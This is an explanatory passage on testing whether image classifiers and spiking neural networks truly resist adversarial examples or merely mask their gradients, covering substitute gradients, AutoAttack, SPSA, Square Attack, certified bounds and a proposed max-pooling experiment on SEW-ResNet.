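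An attack can fail even when it uses logits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* examines an older attack that changes a few pixels at a time. It failed on distilled networks when it used the softmax outputs, because the very large logits made the softmax close to a hard maximum. A version that used the logits also failed, because it did not account for how little some logits affect the answer. For example, a small change to a logit of −100 has no effect on the answer, since the corresponding probability is practically zero.

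### 3. Compare the prediction with the real loss

The researcher now takes a step of size η in the direction sign(g) and compares the measured change in loss with the first-order prediction, a rise of η‖g‖1. Slope makes this comparison at a single step size, but repeating it at several sizes up to ε shows how far from the image the gradient remains useful.

The table gives three imaginary results for a sparse gradient with 30 entries of 0.1, whose ℓ1 norm is 3.

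| Step size | Predicted rise | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.02 | −0.001 |
| 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.10 | 2.5 | −0.004 |

Network A behaves as a stable network with a sparse gradient should, at least in this direction. Network B is vulnerable, but an attacker can find the weakness by following the gradient, so there is no sign of masking. Its sparse gradient at the clean image gives little protection. In network C, the gradient is accurate only very close to the image. Either C is stable or its gradient masks a weakness, and the researcher has to try other directions to tell which.

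To test a sparsity claim, the researcher can change only the input values whose gradient entries are exactly zero. If the network ignores these values, changing them by up to ε should do little harm. Random changes are a poor test because their effects tend to cancel out, so restricting one of the attacks from the next two steps to these values works better.

In a spiking network, a step of 0.001 may not change any neuron's spikes, which leaves the loss exactly the same whatever the surrogate gradient predicts. This is normal for a step function, so the results at larger steps matter more, preferably averaged over many images.

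### 4. Attack with denser substitute gradients

Attackers usually use BPDA on layers that have no useful derivative, but Athalye and colleagues note that it can also provide a better gradient for differentiable networks. To test a sparse gradient, the attacker finds the layers that produce the zeros, leaves them unchanged in the forward pass, and replaces their derivative with a denser one in the backward pass.

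Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, did this for ReLU and max pooling. In place of the ReLU's slope, they used the slope of the smooth SiLU function, which is about 0.26 at −0.5 instead of 0. For max pooling, they divided the gradient among all the positions in a window:

share of position i = exp(t·zᵢ) / Σ exp(t·zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the value at position i and t controls how strongly the larger values dominate. The table shows the shares for a window of four values.

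| Value in the window | Ordinary max-pooling gradient | t = 10 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With t = 0, the gradient is the same as for average pooling.

In one experiment, researchers built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 8/255, and tested them on nine other networks. The ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer. Changing only that layer's derivative raised PGD's average success rate from 17.6% to 21.7%, and that of a version with momentum from 26.9% to 34.4%. Setting more of the gradient to zero at random made the attacks less successful.

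When Wang, Tong and He replaced random zeros in the pooling derivative with ones, the attacks worked best with about 30% of the zeros replaced, so the densest gradient was not the best. They measured only how well the attacks transferred to other networks. A gradient may produce examples that transfer better without making the attack succeed more often on the network it came from, so this result is not evidence that the ResNet-50 masks its gradients.

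If a denser substitute gradient doesn't lower accuracy, the network may be stable or the substitute may be bad. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would have found adversarial examples if there were any. A researcher can check this by first trying the substitute on a similar network with ordinary training, whose accuracy should fall to nearly 0%. For spiking networks, the substitutes should also include surrogates of several shapes and widths.

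### 5. Attack without gradients

AutoAttack is the usual starting point. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which only queries the network.

Croce and Hein included different kinds of attacks in AutoAttack because some attacks fail badly on particular classifiers, and two attacks with similar overall success may succeed on different images. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all of its attacks fail on that image.

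Three of AutoAttack's four parts follow gradients, so a poor surrogate weakens all three. Even for conventional networks, another attack may lower accuracy further than AutoAttack does. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside AutoAttack's figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a later attack, Margin Decomposition, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

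#### SPSA

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient from the network's outputs:

1. Choose a direction v in which every entry is randomly +1 or −1.
2. Measure the loss at x + δv and at x − δv.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply the result by v. This is a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates from many directions, take a step, and repeat.

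Each estimate is rough because all the input values change at once. If the loss is linear, the estimate for entry i is gᵢ plus a random mixture of all other entries. Averaging n estimates leaves an error of about ‖g‖₂/√n. Making this error as small as the nonzero entries takes about 3,000 pairs of queries for a dense gradient with 3,072 entries of 0.001, but only about 30 for a sparse gradient with 30 entries of 0.1. High dimensionality therefore reduces SPSA's accuracy mainly when many input values matter, so SPSA should work relatively well on a network whose gradient is truly sparse.

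The distance δ is just as important. On the rippled line h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), FGSM goes the wrong way at 47% of starting points. With δ = 0.001, SPSA does so almost as often, at 46%. With δ = 0.01, it always goes the right way because the trend outweighs the ripple over that distance. On a staircase, if δ is small, both queries may fall on the same stair and return the same value. Researchers should therefore try several values of δ up to about ε.

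Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack JPEG compression, which has no useful derivative. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the defence kept 15% accuracy under a transfer attack but 0% under SPSA. On CIFAR-10, they reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10% with a budget of 8/255.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA was weaker than a gradient attack, leaving 51% accuracy compared with 47%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This count would reveal a small group of images with masked gradients, which a comparison of overall accuracy can miss. But the same paper describes methods like SPSA as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradients, so the low count is only moderate evidence against masking.

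#### Square Attack

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a random search that works as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
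3. Query the network. Keep the new square if it reduces the margin, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide in the standard setting. Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter processes a small patch, and a square contains more complete patches than any other shape of the same area. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on every image tested, after an average of 73 queries. The average rose to 401 queries when the search changed scattered pixels with independent signs instead of squares.

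Square Attack can be very effective against masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%, while PGD reduced it to 69.2% with one random start and 36.0% with 100. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from differences in the loss reduced it to 32.4%. But on another MNIST defence, PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 4.1%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 6.1%.

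In theory, Square Attack also slows down as the number of inputs grows. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of it converges on smooth functions, but for squares of a fixed size, the number of queries in their guarantee grows quadratically with the number of input values. The real attack usually needs far fewer queries, as the ImageNet result shows. The proof doesn't cover spiking networks, because their output isn't smooth. If a new square leaves every spike count unchanged, the query provides no information and the attack discards the square.

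Randomness in the network is a more serious problem. Suppose a square reduces the margin by 0.01, but the network's randomness typically moves each reading by 0.05. Comparing two single readings then gives the right answer only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 readings on each side raises this to 92%, but the search takes 100 times as many queries. Square Attack also stores the lowest margin measured so far, so one reading that is too low by chance can make it reject good squares for a long time. SPSA handles randomness better because it averages its estimates, though randomness also increases the number of queries it needs.

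### 6. Seek a certified bound

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows each of them up to 17 brightness levels. That makes about 10^3,780 possible images, of which an attack tests perhaps a few thousand. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true risk and the risk that an attack measures the network's obscurity to that attack. Nobody can calculate this gap from the attack alone. A bound that covers every permitted image at once can prove that the known limit on robust accuracy is correct, but failed attacks can't, because a new attack could still lower it.

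Interval bound propagation is a simple way to calculate one. It replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, starting with the pixels and working towards the output. For example, an image might have two pixel values, x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.30, and the network might have three neurons that each output 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise.

| Neuron | Fires when | Range at ε = 0.02 | Range at ε = 0.03 |
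|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.80 | 0.86 to 0.94, fires | 0.84 to 0.96, fires |
| B | x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.34, silent | 0.24 to 0.36, uncertain |
| C | x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.34, silent | 0.24 to 0.36, uncertain |

The score for the correct class is 2A − 1.5B − 1.5C, and the network is right when this score is positive. At ε = 0.02, only A fires, so the score is 2 for every permitted change, which proves that the network is robust at this image for that ε. The gradient at this image is zero, but it doesn't hide a successful attack within that range.

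At ε = 0.03, the method has to allow for both B and C firing, which would give a score of −1, so it can't prove that the network is robust. But B and C can never fire together, because x₁ − x₂ cannot be both above 0.35 and below 0.25. The method misses this because it treats each neuron separately. The true lowest score is 0.5, so the network is still robust. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that the network is vulnerable.

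Such losses build up from layer to layer. Time steps make them worse in spiking networks, because a method that can't determine whether a neuron fired also can't determine whether the neuron's potential returned to zero. Bounds for large networks are usually useful only if the network was trained to be easy to certify. Uesato and colleagues describe the general idea as replacing the attacker's problem with a relaxed version that a computer can solve exactly, then training the network to keep the two answers close.

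Randomised smoothing scales better. As *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) defines it, the smoothed classifier scores each class by how often the original network chooses it when the image has random normal noise added. If the top class has a probability of at least p, where p is more than half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so this certificate covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 1.5/255. It also applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, whose sparse gradients were the subject of the claim.

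Attacks and certificates can be combined to bound the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Yadav and colleagues estimated this distance for each of 388 images by varying AutoAttack's budget to find the smallest one at which it succeeded. That budget is an upper limit on the distance, and a certificate gives a lower limit. In the three-neuron example, interval bounds certify every budget below 0.025, while the nearest adversarial example is just beyond 0.05. If an attack succeeds inside a certified region, one of the programs has a bug. Talluri reports that a benchmark revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

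### A proposed test of max pooling

When Luu and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in SEW-ResNet18, which changed both the network and the attacker's gradient, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD fell from 34.33% to 25.72%. Step 4 suggests a direct way to test the effect of the gradient alone:

1. Take the trained network with max pooling and leave its weights and forward pass unchanged.
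2. Run PGD with the ordinary max-pooling gradient, using the original settings of seven steps of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Run it again from the same starting points, using the average-pooling gradient in the backward pass only.
4. Compare the two results image by image.

The max-pooling gradient can be correct at a point and still miss inputs that matter after a small move. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the output of a max-pooling window with the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.20 and 0.10, and can change each value directly in steps of 0.01. At first, the gradient is correctly nonzero only for 0.50. After one step, the two largest values are tied, so PGD has to lower them in turn, and the output after three steps is 0.48. With the average-pooling gradient, PGD lowers both values at every step, and the output after three steps is 0.47. The difference could matter in an attack with only seven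 steps.

| Accuracy with the average-pooling gradient | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Close to 34.33% | The pooling zeros hid little from this attack, or the substitute is poor |
| Between 25.72% and 34.33% | Some of the apparent robustness was masking |
| 25.72% or below | Masking could account for the whole difference |
| Above 34.33% | The average-pooling gradient is a worse guide, so the test decides nothing |

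The 25.72% figure is only a reference point because it comes from a network with different weights. If the new gradient lowers accuracy, the researcher should also strengthen the attack on the average-pooling network before comparing the two networks. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the sampling error at these accuracies is about half a percentage point, so even a modest fall would be detectable.

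This test is still a proposal. The closest published experiment, by Wang, Tong and He, used conventional networks and measured transfer. The least effective setting of t was 0, which gives the average-pooling gradient, although it still beat the ordinary attack. That comparison also included the new ReLU slope, so it doesn't show that average pooling's gradient would help by itself. The spiking test should therefore include t = 10 or similar values as well as t = 0, and count an image as misclassified if any version of the attack succeeds.

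There is some evidence that the basic attack can work on networks of this general kind. In the same study, Luu and colleagues trained Spiking-ResNets, an older family of spiking residual networks. On CIFAR-100, PGD reduced Spiking-ResNet34's accuracy from 21.20% to 1.64%, and SEW-ResNet34's from 41.81% to 13.25%. If both networks used the same phase coding and arctangent surrogate, as the shared settings suggest, those two features alone don't always defeat PGD. But Spiking-ResNet18's accuracy fell only from 23.23% to 11.15%, so PGD's effect varied even within the older family.

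Square Attack would be a good next test, because a trained SEW-ResNet always gives the same output for the same image. SPSA would also work with a suitable δ. If the phase code has eight bits, a δ far below 1/256 would leave most pixels' spikes unchanged. Either attack could also find adversarial examples that the pooling test would miss because the arctangent surrogate or the phase code hides them.
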